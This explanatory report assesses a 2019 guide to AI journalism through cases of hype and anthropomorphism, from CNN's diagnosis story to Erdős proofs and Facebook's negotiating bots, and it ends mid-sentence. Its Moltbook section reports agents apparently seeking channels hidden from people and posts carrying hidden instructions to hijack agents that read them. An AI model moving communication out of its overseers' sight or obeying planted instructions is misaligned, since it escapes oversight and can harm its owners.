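# Skynet Today's 2019 guide to covering AI, and how well its advice held up

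## What the guide says and where it came from

"AI Coverage Best Practices, According to AI Researchers" is a list of advice for journalists who write about artificial intelligence (AI). Skynet Today, a website where AI experts explain AI news to the public, published it in 2019. The writers, who were AI researchers, thought that the worst reporting on their field drew more on science fiction than on science, and that even careful reporters could mislead readers through small choices of words and pictures.

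In 2019 almost every AI system did one job. A few years later, language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text, had become the basis of chatbots that translate, write programs and do mathematics. Advice that was accurate when the researchers gave it may therefore have become bad advice.

### Skynet Today and the AI news of 2019

Andrey Kurenkov founded Skynet Today and mainly runs it, according to the site's weekly newsletter, Last Week in AI. The site is named after the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, which were the standard comparison in AI stories in 2019. A VentureBeat columnist called the Terminator the "undisputed heavyweight champion" of supposed proof that machines are out to destroy humanity, with the robot maker Boston Dynamics' videos a close second, in *AI Weekly Boston Dynamics robots are terrifying by design* (2019). Skynet Today published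 its own article on those robots under the heading "impressive, but far from the Terminator".

The site usually worked this way, setting an alarming story beside the research. Last Week in AI's editorial *Job loss due to AI* starts with a much-cited 2013 Oxford estimate that automation put as much as 47% of US jobs at risk, and with two headlines about AI coming for readers' jobs. The writers then summarise later studies and argue that AI's near-term effect on work will most likely be no more disruptive than that of earlier automation. They still want governments to help workers through the change, since it will hit some countries and income groups harder than others. This goes beyond fact-checking, because it replaces one forecast with a calmer one that can also be wrong.

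Most AI systems at the time were narrow, meaning each could do one task or a small set of tasks. General AI would match the breadth of human ability. The University of Alberta's *4 things you should know about AI*, an undated explainer, illustrates it with robots from films. The November 2019 issue of Last Week in AI includes three examples of narrow AI. Microsoft had software for diagnosing cervical cancer, Disney's researchers had a robotic arm that slowed down to avoid unnerving people, and another group had a program that turned flat microscope images into three-dimensional ones.

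Reporters could still make narrow systems look general. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI showed a robotic hand turning a Rubik's cube. A critique in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, points out two facts that viewers of the video could easily miss. The cube contained Bluetooth sensors, and even in the best case the hand solved only 20% of fully scrambled cubes. The Washington Post reported that the researchers had not "explicitly programmed" the machine to solve the puzzle. It later printed a correction because the research was about handling the cube, not working out the solution. Readers came away crediting the hand with reasoning, when the real result was its dexterity. This is a clear case of hype, meaning claims about what an AI system can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence.

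In *On the sensationalism of artificial intelligence news*, Santos (2019) blames frequent sensational AI coverage on the hunt for clicks and a lack of understanding, though Santos, a software engineer, admits to guessing. A critique on Zeus News also blames AI companies. Its writer argues that AI stories have an audience whatever happens in the field on a given day, and that the resulting hype often comes from the publicity blogs of DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook. If so, better wording by journalists would solve at most part of the problem.

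GPT-2, the language model OpenAI announced in 2019, fitted the narrow description badly. OpenAI's *Better language models* lists dialogue, translation and speech recognition among the likely uses of such models, and misleading news articles, impersonation and spam among the likely abuses. OpenAI held back parts of the work because of these likely abuses. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* describes an instant uproar among machine-learning researchers, one of whom suggested that the company call itself "AIGatekeeper". By November OpenAI had released the full version, and the newsletter linked to the story under the heading "Concerns & Hype".

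### Wording, imagery and analogy

*AI Coverage Best Practices, According to AI Researchers* opens with how widely AI coverage varies in quality. Kurenkov contrasts the "outrageously inaccurate" portrayals in tabloid and clickbait outlets with the work of The New York Times and Wired, singling out Cade Metz and Tom Simonite there as reporters who consistently get AI right. The guide is aimed mostly at the better outlets. Kurenkov writes that even responsible coverage can spread subtle misconceptions "through choice of wording, imagery, or analogy", often without the journalist intending it.

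The newsletter published this introduction under Kurenkov's name, though the text uses "we", and then linked to the list on Skynet Today's site. The text of the list could not be found, so no individual rule can safely be credited to the guide. The rest of this report uses Kurenkov's point about wording, imagery and analogy as its standard.

Santos recalls an example of misleading wording from 2015, when a machine picked up a factory worker and crushed him to death. Headlines that a robot had killed a man were true in a sense, but some outlets told the story as if the machine had done it knowingly, when it was automatic and had no autonomy. Describing a machine as if it had human thoughts, wishes or intentions is called anthropomorphism.

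Subtler examples appear in the newspapers that Kurenkov admired. In *AI reporting pitfalls*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) quote a sentence from The New York Times: "Artificial intelligence is starting to take over repetitive tasks in classrooms, like grading". They object that such sentences give software an agency it lacks. The sentence leaves out the people who bought the grading program and switched it on. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, a US policy organisation, recommends in its rubric that journalists write that a company uses the AI to do something, and that they choose verbs such as "generates" or "processes" over "writes", "believes" or "understands".

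These examples support Kurenkov's claim that good newspapers make these mistakes too, but they are weaker evidence that the mistakes mislead anyone. English speakers say that the dishwasher took over the washing-up without thinking that it has intentions. The Aspen rubric also puts "writes" in the same class as "believes", but a journalist could reasonably use "writes", which describes an output that anyone can inspect, and avoid "believes", which describes a mind.

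There is less dispute about imagery. In *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan looked at more than 50 stories from five publications and objected to the use of humanoid robot images on articles that have nothing to do with robots. A photograph of a metal face above a story on grading software misleads readers before they start reading.

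The guide's advice on analogy covers comparisons to the Terminator and any others that make a machine seem to learn or perform as people do. The Next Web's *The future of AI journalism is less hyperbole and smarter readers* (2020) describes how the press treated two Facebook chatbots in 2017 as the birth of Skynet.

All three shape what a story presents as dangerous. The Royal Society's *How we talk about AI and why it matters* notes that ways of talking about AI can steer attention towards a concern or away from it. The harms it lists already existed: search engines showed women fewer advertisements for well-paid jobs, and software that courts use to predict reoffending had racial disparities. A critic featured in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* objects that stories that put human extinction first draw attention away from discrimination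 and environmental harm.

Risk framing is a journalist's choice of which dangers of AI to present, how likely to make them seem and whom to quote on them. Every story about risk has some framing, including one that dismisses the risk. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* complained that doomsday headlines kept quoting Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, neither of them an AI researcher.

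### What the survey can support

Kurenkov writes that the list was inspired by the writers' own observations and those of researchers they surveyed online and at the Stanford AI Lab. This is a weaker claim than the title's "according to AI researchers", which sounds like the result of a poll. The introduction doesn't include the number of respondents, the questions or how the writers found the people who answered. Readers therefore can't tell from it how many researchers supported each piece of advice, or whether any disagreed.

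A survey like this is useful for collecting complaints. A vision researcher will notice errors that a language researcher would miss, and a few dozen answers might cover most of the common ones. But the survey cannot show how widespread a complaint is among AI researchers. One university laboratory in California does not represent researchers in industry or other countries well, and people who answer an online request about bad journalism are probably those who are annoyed by it.

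In the same year, researchers at the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at the University of Oxford, used a more exacting method to study which AI academics the news mentions. They took the most prominent scholars according to Google Scholar and searched 34 British and 80 American outlets from September 1980 to September 2019 for variants of each name alongside words to do with AI. They then modelled the number of mentions against five factors, including the scholar's field, gender, length of career and links to industry. They warned that their results apply to prominent scholars and not to everyone who works on AI. Readers can dispute any of these choices because the researchers published them, whereas Skynet Today's introduction gives no comparable details.

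Even a bigger sample would not have settled Kurenkov's claim about misconceptions, because the claim is partly about readers. AI researchers know when a description of a system is false, but they have no special knowledge of what a newspaper reader concludes from it. Testing the claim would mean showing people different versions of a story and asking what they believed afterwards.

Researchers aren't neutral about the coverage either. Kurenkov concedes this when he calls them "invested" in how the media portray AI. The lurid stories they remember may not be typical. According to the Reuters Institute's article, several studies have found that news about AI is generally positive, even uncritical, and that industry sets much of the agenda. Researchers may well notice a killer-robot headline more readily than a flattering product story.

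Kurenkov also admits, to the writers' credit, that researchers themselves do not always follow the list. The November 2019 newsletter provides an example. It summarises an official investigation into a fatal crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. The car's software kept switching between classifying a pedestrian as "bicycle" and "other", then delayed braking for a second so that the human operator could respond. The account is careful and clear, but it describes the car as having "realized" it was about to hit something.

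### A forerunner from 2017

Two years earlier, Julian Togelius, who ran a research group at New York University, had posted an open letter to journalists on a personal blog. Each recommendation in *Some advice for journalists writing about artificial intelligence* (Togelius, 2017) follows from a point to "keep in mind". A columnist at UnHerd, a British opinion site, called the post brilliant. Kurenkov's introduction does not mention it, so it is a forerunner only in the sense that it came first.

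Togelius first warns reporters not to assume that any one researcher knows what is going on in AI as a whole, because the field is so large that Togelius could follow perhaps a fifth of the talks at its big conferences. Togelius advises them to check with someone in a different branch. The field is also old. The neural networks of 2017 had roots in the 1980s and 1990s, and earlier ones in the 1940s. Togelius therefore suggests that reporters with an exciting new result find a researcher who is at least middle-aged and can say which old idea it improves on.

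Togelius adds that everyone is selling something, whether a start-up seeking investors or a professor seeking citations. The remedy is to call a researcher whom the story's subjects did not suggest. This advice has held up well. The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports a study of The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, which found a more positive tone where only developers or vendors discussed their own AI.

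Togelius also points out that much of a system's apparent intelligence comes from its builders, who prepare the data, write parts of the program by hand or restate the problem to make it easier. A reporter can reveal this by asking how the system would do on a slightly different problem. Asking that question would have improved the Rubik's cube story.

Togelius also wanted journalists to stop using the phrase "an AI", because it suggests a single machine mind when there are only separate programs. Togelius had not heard of any AI system that could do more than a few different tasks, and thought it safe to assume that one that played games could not also draw cats. One commenter thought it was too late to object, since the phrase had become an ordinary noun for an artificially intelligent agent. Another pointed out that Togelius had used "an artificial intelligence" in a different post.

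Togelius mostly advises journalists on whom to call and what to ask, while Kurenkov's introduction advises them on the words, pictures and comparisons in the finished article. Later guides have developed both kinds of advice. The guide from LSE (2021) tells reporters to ask what data a system used, what its error rate is and why it fails on certain inputs. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) instead advises language researchers on how to talk to the press.

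### Two tests

Whether the guide held up depends on whether journalists followed its advice and, separately, whether the advice was still right after AI systems had changed.

The first is about the stories, since there is no good way to find out which reporters had read the guide, and a story can meet its standard even if the writer had never heard of the guide. It was not considered essential reading. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), a paper on hype among researchers, recommends three sets of guidance to journalists, but not Skynet Today's.

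The answer to the second question depends on what AI systems can do. In 2022, Kapoor and Narayanan listed as their first pitfall describing AI systems as acting without human supervision, or implying that they soon might. Since then, companies have begun selling AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. A reporter who describes agents this way may fall into the pitfall and still be accurate. Togelius told journalists to ask whether the same neural network really played two different video games, and hinted that it did not. Reporters should still ask, but they can no longer assume that the answer is no.

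## Hype: a medical study in 2019 and mathematical proofs in 2025 and 2026

### CNN's story about diagnosis

In September 2019 CNN published an article headlined "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease", about a review in the medical journal The Lancet Digital Health. The reviewers collected research on deep learning, a technique in which layered neural networks learn patterns from large numbers of examples, to compare how well these systems and health-care professionals recognise disease in medical images.

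*A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (2019) reviewed 82 of the 31,587 studies found in its search, according to its abstract. Only 25 of the 82 tested a system on data from outside the sample used to develop it, and only 14 of those 25 also tested professionals on the same images. In these 14 studies, the systems detected 87.0% of the cases of disease and the professionals 86.4%. The systems correctly identified 92.5% of the healthy cases and the professionals 90.5%. Both differences are well within the margins of error, and the reviewers used the most accurate result from each study.

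The reviewers concluded that the two performed equally well, so CNN's hedged headline wasn't false. But they also called it "a major finding" that so few studies had made a proper comparison, and warned that poor reporting made the accuracy figures hard to interpret. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Lancet: Many AI studies lack quality and depth*, Alastair Denniston, the eye specialist who led the review, said his team had high confidence in the design and reporting of fewer than 1% of more than 20,500 articles. That percentage is probably unfair to the field, since the search also returned papers on other questions, such as how well software outlines regions of an image. Fourteen out of 82 is a better measure, though still a poor result.

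CNN's article gave readers a different impression. Its picture showed a robot arm shaking hands with a person, although the systems were software for finding patterns in images. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, counted nine faults in the article. They quote its explanation that deep learning uses algorithms and data "to emulate human intelligence", which is not what deep learning does. They also object to the statement that AI might diagnose disease as successfully as professionals, because the systems did only a small part of what a diagnosis involves. The Los Angeles Times' *The artificial intelligence field is infected with hype* (2022) adds that CNN did not make clear how few diseases the result covered.

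The worst problem was probably the order of the material. Franz Kiraly, a statistician at University College London, had told reporters that the real story was that "the general standard of evaluating performance of AI is shoddy". CNN put this at the end of its article. The remark came from *expert reaction to a study looking at the effectiveness of AI*, a set of comments gathered for journalists by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science. In the same document, the geneticist David Curtis points out that many of the studies did not give doctors information they would have had in a real clinic. Anyone writing about the review could have led with these points.

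CNN's headline closely followed the one on the journal's own press release, which Medical Xpress reprinted as *First systematic review and meta-analysis suggests AI may be as effective* (2019), but CNN changed "health professionals" to "medical specialists", which is a stronger claim. AuntMinnieEurope, a news site for radiologists, also quoted a Lancet press release but made the better choice of putting the poor quality of the research in its headline. Fortune's *Is A.I. better at diagnosing illnesses than doctors?* (Vanian, 2020) covered a paper in The BMJ, another medical journal, which found that many studies of this kind had exaggerated their conclusions.

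### The eighteen pitfalls

Kapoor and Narayanan's checklist has four groups of pitfalls: false comparisons between people and machines, exaggerated or untestable claims, reliance on people with something to sell, and limitations that the reporter leaves out or plays down. They found the most faults, 19, in a December 2019 New York Times article about Bakpax, a company that sold grading software. The Times reported that the grader "teaches itself how to score", but it compared students' answers with correct ones that people had entered. The Times also cited a study as evidence for machine learning in teaching, but the study never mentions machine learning. AI as Normal Technology notes that Bakpax shut down in May 2022.

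The stories behind the checklist came from The New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. Because the checklist gives an example of each pitfall but doesn't count how many stories had it, it is good evidence that respected outlets make these mistakes but not of how often.

One of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples has aged badly. Their checklist, published on 30 September 2022, lists a prediction from a 2021 New York Times article, that clumsy chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational", among unjustified claims about future progress. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later, and the prediction proved right. The complaint was still fair, since a reporter who makes a forecast should give a reason for it. But journalists who avoid unsupported predictions will sometimes leave out true ones, and their readers would have had little warning of ChatGPT.

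### Stories that start with a company

CNN took its angle from a journal, but the angle more often comes from industry. In 2018, researchers at the Reuters Institute analyzed 760 articles about AI from six British outlets and found that nearly 60% were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry also supplied 33% of the individual sources, almost twice as many as universities did. Researchers in Canada found that the press there treated AI more as business news than as science and quoted very few critics. A later review of 30 published studies found that most described coverage as largely positive.

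The researchers counted where stories came from and what tone they took but did not check their accuracy, so none of this shows that the stories were wrong. The same is true of the study that linked vendor-only stories in three American newspapers to a more positive tone. The Objective describes that study without giving the number of articles or the size of the difference. The link could mean that reporters write warmly because they have heard only from the vendor, or that they don't look for a second source when the story is a minor product launch.

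Journalists disagree about how much to trust these sources. Jasmine Sun, a contributing writer at The Atlantic, told The Objective that technology executives generally believe their own forecasts, while Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the companies have an incentive to mislead reporters. A reporter doesn't have to settle this disagreement, since even a sincere source can be wrong.

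### Ten problems that people had already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions, many of them still unanswered. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that lists each one as "open" or "solved". In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, posted that the company's model GPT-5 had dealt with ten problems "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, the company's vice-president for science, then repeated the news, but his post called the ten problems "previously unsolved".

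GPT-5 had found papers in which people had already solved the problems. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and said that "open" on the website meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Weil's post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. Part of the trouble was the phrase "found solutions", which can mean working out a proof or looking one up. The Decoder, an AI news site, thought people were overlooking the real achievement, because a model that can track down scattered papers is useful to mathematicians.

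Fortune, The Decoder and eWeek all got this story right, but they deserve only limited credit because Bloom had corrected the claim before they wrote about it. Some commentators then concluded too much from the mistake. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took it as the latest sign that the company's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". The mistake was a sign of careless publicity, but it was weak evidence about what the next model could do.

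### The unit distance proof

Seven months later OpenAI made a much bigger claim, and it was true. If someone draws $n$ dots on a sheet of paper, how many pairs can be exactly one inch apart? Nine dots in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. In 1946 Erdős showed that a grid with a carefully chosen spacing does slightly better, giving about $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs, where $C$ is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that this was true of every arrangement, and most experts agreed.

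On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, the model had found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero. One explicit version of the argument gives a $\delta$ of only about $6 \times 10^{-38}$, and the mathematician Will Sawin later raised it to 0.014. Any such $\delta$ disproves the conjecture because it does not shrink as $n$ grows. The model replaced the number system behind Erdős's grid with much larger ones from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics.

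Nine outside mathematicians, including Bloom and Sawin, worked through the proof. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a shorter version that they had verified, along with their individual comments. The proof has also been checked in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a Lean version in 14,831 lines of code that takes only two older theorems as given. A separate project did the same in about 33,000 lines.

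Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* is a good example of how to cover such a result, apart from its illustration of a human head made of pink dots. It reports that OpenAI had approached the mathematicians privately, and that no outsider had seen the model's original output, only an edited version of its reasoning. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, one of the nine, told the magazine that the proof contained ideas very close to earlier work that it did not credit. She said this would be "professional malpractice" in a person who knew that work. Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, also accepted the result as correct and discussed what it meant for checking proofs, crediting ideas and keeping research open.

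### What a reporter could have asked

Asking a mathematician whether the solutions were correct, the most obvious check, would not have exposed the problem with the October claim, because the solutions GPT-5 had found were real. A reporter needed to ask what "open" meant and who had looked for an earlier solution, and one message to Bloom would have been enough to find out.

This question remained useful after the models improved. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, announced that a language model had solved Problem 333 on Bloom's list. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. By 4 January Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, had used a model to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof. The same month a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 conjectures that the website listed as open. They solved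 four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Claiming a new result was much safer for the unit distance problem, because it was famous and the leading researchers on it knew exactly how far anyone had got.

Reporters should also ask to see the proof and find out who has checked it. There was no new proof to show in October, but OpenAI published one in May, so any mathematician could look for a mistake. That matters more than the company having chosen the first people to check it. Outsiders can't do this with a product like Bakpax when only the seller knows how it works, so a reporter covering one needs independent sources much more. It also matters what a source means by "checked". Bloom complains of 100- to 200-page papers whose authors had AI write and check the proof without any person reading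 it. Asking a chatbot whether a proof is correct gives far less assurance than running it through Lean.

A third question is what people contributed. For the unit distance proof, Alon and colleagues explain that the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. They also trace crucial ideas in the argument to earlier mathematicians. Garland (2026), in *An AI Breakthrough Just Solved An 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, sensibly advises readers to ask for proof, since AI companies have plenty to gain from breakthroughs. But the headline ends by claiming that AI "Proved Humans Wrong", which presents work that relied on decades of human research as a contest between AI and people.

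Readers could not have reliably judged the claims by who made them. Sellke helped announce the false breakthrough and also worked on the real one, which Bloom vouched for after debunking the first.

### When systems stopped being narrow

In 2019 a reporter could safely stress that AI systems were narrow. The ones in CNN's story only sorted medical images. In 2022 Kapoor and Narayanan still objected to comparisons with human skills partly because AI tools "only work in a narrow range of settings". By 2026 a reporter could no longer safely assume this. Cautiously calling the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture a narrow mathematics program would have misinformed readers, because it was a general-purpose model. OpenAI says that it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or set it up to search for proofs.

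Researchers at the Reuters Institute made a related criticism in 2018, writing that British coverage led readers to expect technologies "capable of solving nearly any problem". That expectation had little basis then, and it is still exaggerated, though it now has some basis in what AI can do.

AI systems have become broader, but tests of them are often as narrow as ever. *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, a commentary on a later medical study, makes much the same complaint as Kapoor and Narayanan made about CNN. The model in the study suggested possible diagnoses from information that the emergency staff had already gathered. It did not examine patients, decide whom to treat first or order tests. So a reporter should still say which task the researchers tested, even when the system can do many others.

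Reporters should also ask where the test data came from. CJR's *How to report better on artificial intelligence*, a guide that Kapoor wrote with two journalists, recommends asking whether a high score was measured on data held back from the original collection or on realistic cases. Its example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used the tool before researchers at the University of Michigan tested it in 2021 and found that it worked much worse than the seller had claimed. The Lancet reviewers had found the same weakness in most of the diagnosis studies.

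For general models, the most useful figure is often the number of failures. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems, but its announcement doesn't include the number of problems or how many the model failed to solve. Google DeepMind disclosed more in May 2026. Its best system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems without human help, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem, according to Quanta Magazine. Solving nine open problems is remarkable, but the system failed on more than 97% of them, and a story that left out either fact would mislead readers.

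Reporters need evidence for an AI's limits just as much as for its achievements. Scientific American's otherwise careful article stated as fact that groundbreaking ideas were still beyond language models, but experts disagreed about this. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, wrote that current models could have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Daniel Litt, also one of the nine, thought the model had been lucky to find a problem where experts had missed a fairly simple approach, but guessed that such problems would turn out not to be rare. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances by an unreleased model, including solutions to three more of Erdős's problems.

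## Anthropomorphism: chatbots with a secret language and a robot columnist

### What Facebook's bots were doing

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook and the Georgia Institute of Technology published *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a paper on training chatbots to bargain. Two bots negotiated in typed English over how to divide a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own point values for the items, adding up to ten for the whole set, and could not see the other's values. If they failed to agree, both scored zero.

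The training had two stages. First the bots learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people whom the researchers had hired online. These bots produced fluent English but gave in too easily. The researchers then let bots practise against each other and used reinforcement learning, a method that makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Roughly, each word that a bot produced earned a credit of

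$$\gamma^{T-t}(r-\mu)$$

where $r$ is the bot's final score, $\mu$ is its average score so far, and $T-t$ is how far the word came from the end of the conversation. The researchers set $\gamma$ at 0.95, so later words counted slightly more. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the words are good English. If "to me to me to me" happened to come before a good deal, the training made it more likely, and a partner whose training was still going on could adjust to it.

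When the researchers updated both bots in this way, the conversations drifted away from English. They therefore froze one bot so that it kept imitating people. They trained the other on the human conversations for one round after every four rounds of reward training. The resulting bots could bargain with people, few of whom seemed to realise that they were talking to a machine. The best version averaged 4.6 points to the humans' 4.2, but reached a deal in only 57% of conversations.

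It isn't clear how much of a language the bots had. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said that repeating a word five times could mean that a bot wanted five of an item. But a Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic only that such exchanges "sometimes still led to successful negotiations". In Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017), a linguist accepts "language" in the loose sense of "machine language", but doubts that the bots' output had the word and sentence structures of a human language.

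### How a changed setting became a shutdown

The idea that the bots had their own language came from Facebook, which said in its announcement of 14 June that they had "developed their own language for negotiating" and could "think intelligently about what to say". The Atlantic reported on the language that week, and on 20 June it printed a long exchange between bots called Bob and Alice, which other outlets quoted all summer.

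On 14 July, Co.Design, a site belonging to the magazine Fast Company, asked in a headline whether "we" should stop AI from inventing languages. The fact-checking site Snopes found no fear-mongering in the article, which included the researchers' explanation that they wanted bots that could talk to people. But Co.Design summarised events by saying that researchers noticed the new language and "Then they stopped it." Slashdot repeated this summary in *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*. Anyone who copied that line without the explanation left the researchers' reason open to speculation. On 15 July, Elon Musk told American governors that AI threatened the existence of civilisation, and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, soon called such talk irresponsible.

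BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, traced one route the story took from there. Inquisitr published a version on 29 July that compared the bots to Skynet. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr the next day, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets took the story from IANS. Gadgets 360's version, *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand*, reported that Facebook had acted because "things got out of hand", and that it had done so days after Musk criticised Zuckerberg's understanding of AI. Checking the June paper would have disproved this, since Lewis and colleagues had described the fix there weeks before the quarrel.

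Other outlets gave a motive for the shutdown. BGR's headline described Facebook's engineers as being in a "panic", according to Quartz. EEJournal's *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language*, summarizing a Digital Journal article, attributes the decision to fears of losing control of AI. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* recounts that the Sun in Britain asked whether machines were taking over, and that an Australian television channel announced an "artificial intelligence emergency".

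The claim that the bots were "shut down" had some truth to it. Mike Lewis, who led the paper, told Snopes that "we stopped those experiments", but added that by this standard every AI researcher shuts down AI whenever they stop a job on a computer. Co.Design's writer, Mark Wilson, told BOOM that reprogramming the bots probably did mean shutting them down for a moment. The newspapers got the reason badly wrong. Once a reporter had described the bots as keeping secrets, fear seemed the obvious explanation for stopping them, so reporters could suggest it without inventing a quotation.

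The corrections came quickly. Batra complained on 31 July that the coverage was "clickbaity and irresponsible", and the BBC assigned a technology reporter to look into the claims, according to The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017). IANS also reported Batra's complaint, but Business Standard ran the report under the headline *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), which still called the episode a malfunction.

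### Moltbook

At the end of January 2026, a similar story spread about Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents could post and people could only watch. Some agents appeared to ask for encrypted channels that people could not read. One science website reported that the network threatened a "total purge" of humanity, and a technology site reported that an AI wanted others "to invent a secret language". Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which people can no longer control machines.

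For *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, Kahn (2026) asked Batra, who by then ran a company making AI agents, about the comparison. Batra thought that people were again attributing intentions to things with "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations". Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, also reports that one researcher traced the three most widely shared screenshots about private channels and found that two led back to the accounts of people marketing AI messaging apps, while the third showed a post that had never existed.

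That result badly undermines the headlines, but it covers only three screenshots. Kahn could not establish how many of the other posts reflected what owners had told their agents to write, and Batra did not know either. Some agents may well have asked for privacy without anybody telling them to.

Even then, the cause would have been almost the opposite of the one in 2017. Facebook's bots stopped sounding human because their training didn't reward human-sounding language, whereas the agents on Moltbook alarmed people because they sounded so human. The agents ran on language models whose training was over, so nothing on the site changed the models. Such a model produces text that fits its context. On a forum for robots, that means text resembling science fiction or messages from the many people who ask to continue a conversation in private. Batra suspected that the models had also trained on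 news stories about the Facebook bots. Once one agent had posted about robot consciousness, its post became part of the text that other agents were responding to.

Kahn calls reinforcement learning "only a tiny bit" of current models' training, which probably understates its role, since developers now use it heavily to improve models' reasoning and their performance as agents. The explanation still holds, because the agents were not being rewarded for anything on Moltbook. Kahn does expect that agents that keep learning while working together could develop codes people struggle to read. Researchers at OpenAI had already seen simple versions of this in 2017.

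The bigger difference was in what the systems could do. Facebook's bots divided up imaginary hats, while many agents on Moltbook used OpenClaw, software that let them operate programs on their owners' computers. One analysis found that 2.6% of posts contained hidden instructions meant to hijack any agent that read them. Kahn writes that for systems like these the difference between imitating a plot and plotting "may become somewhat moot". Reporters who had learned from 2017 only that such stories are silly would have missed a real danger, which existed whether or not any agent intended harm.

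### A columnist and a sentient chatbot

Between the two episodes, language models became fluent enough that journalists could quote them at length. In September 2020 the Guardian ran a column credited to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" In a note below the column, the editors explained that the model had been told to argue that people have nothing to fear from AI, and given an opening paragraph in which an AI introduces itself. It produced eight essays. The editors picked the best parts of each, cut some lines and moved others around.

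There was no robot, and the word "entire" left out most of the human work. People chose the subject, the argument and the narrator, then decided which sentences to publish. To its credit, the Guardian disclosed this, and it compared the editing favourably with what many human columns need. But it did not publish the eight originals, so readers couldn't tell whether GPT-3 could sustain an argument for a whole page, the most interesting thing the experiment could have shown.

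In June 2022 The Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, meaning able to have feelings. In *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, Shardlow and Przybyła (2022) call the article's treatment of AI ethics balanced but object to some of its wording. The article describes the chatbot as "talking about its rights and personhood", and they object because talking implies agency. They also object to the statement that "the AI was able to change Lemoine's mind" about one of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which suggests that LaMDA set out to persuade him.

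Some of this is too strict. Few readers would be misled by "talking" in a story about a chatbot, and Shardlow and Przybyła accept that the weather can change a person's mind. Two of the five passages they criticise report what Lemoine said, and a journalist can't change a source's beliefs when those beliefs are the news. They also admit that only one of them judged the wording, and that neither believed beforehand that LaMDA was sentient.

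Their point about prompting is much stronger. Early in the transcript he published, Lemoine told LaMDA that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. Google's researchers had already shown that LaMDA would answer questions as Mount Everest if the prompt gave it that role. As with the Guardian's column, a person had given the model its role before it responded. A reporter could have tested the effect of Lemoine's prompt by starting a new conversation with the opposite assumption.

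Shardlow and Przybyła go further and argue that LaMDA cannot be conscious. They rely on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another and rules out consciousness in networks where signals travel in only one direction. Someone who rejects that theory can reject the conclusion. But the Post's readers could see how little evidence there was without a theory of consciousness. Lemoine later wrote that his opinion about LaMDA rested on religious beliefs.

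### Scoring a sentence

Researchers also use this kind of language. Shardlow and Przybyła read 100 summaries of papers from a 2022 language technology conference. They found that 81 involved language models and judged that 32 of those described the models in human terms. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, built a program that scores sentences for such language so they could compare researchers with journalists on a much larger scale.

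One of their examples is "The machine learning model will start to become aware of the visual world." The program blanks out the first four words. It then uses a language model to estimate how likely the gap is to contain "he", "she" or another human pronoun, and how likely it is to contain "it" or "its". The score is

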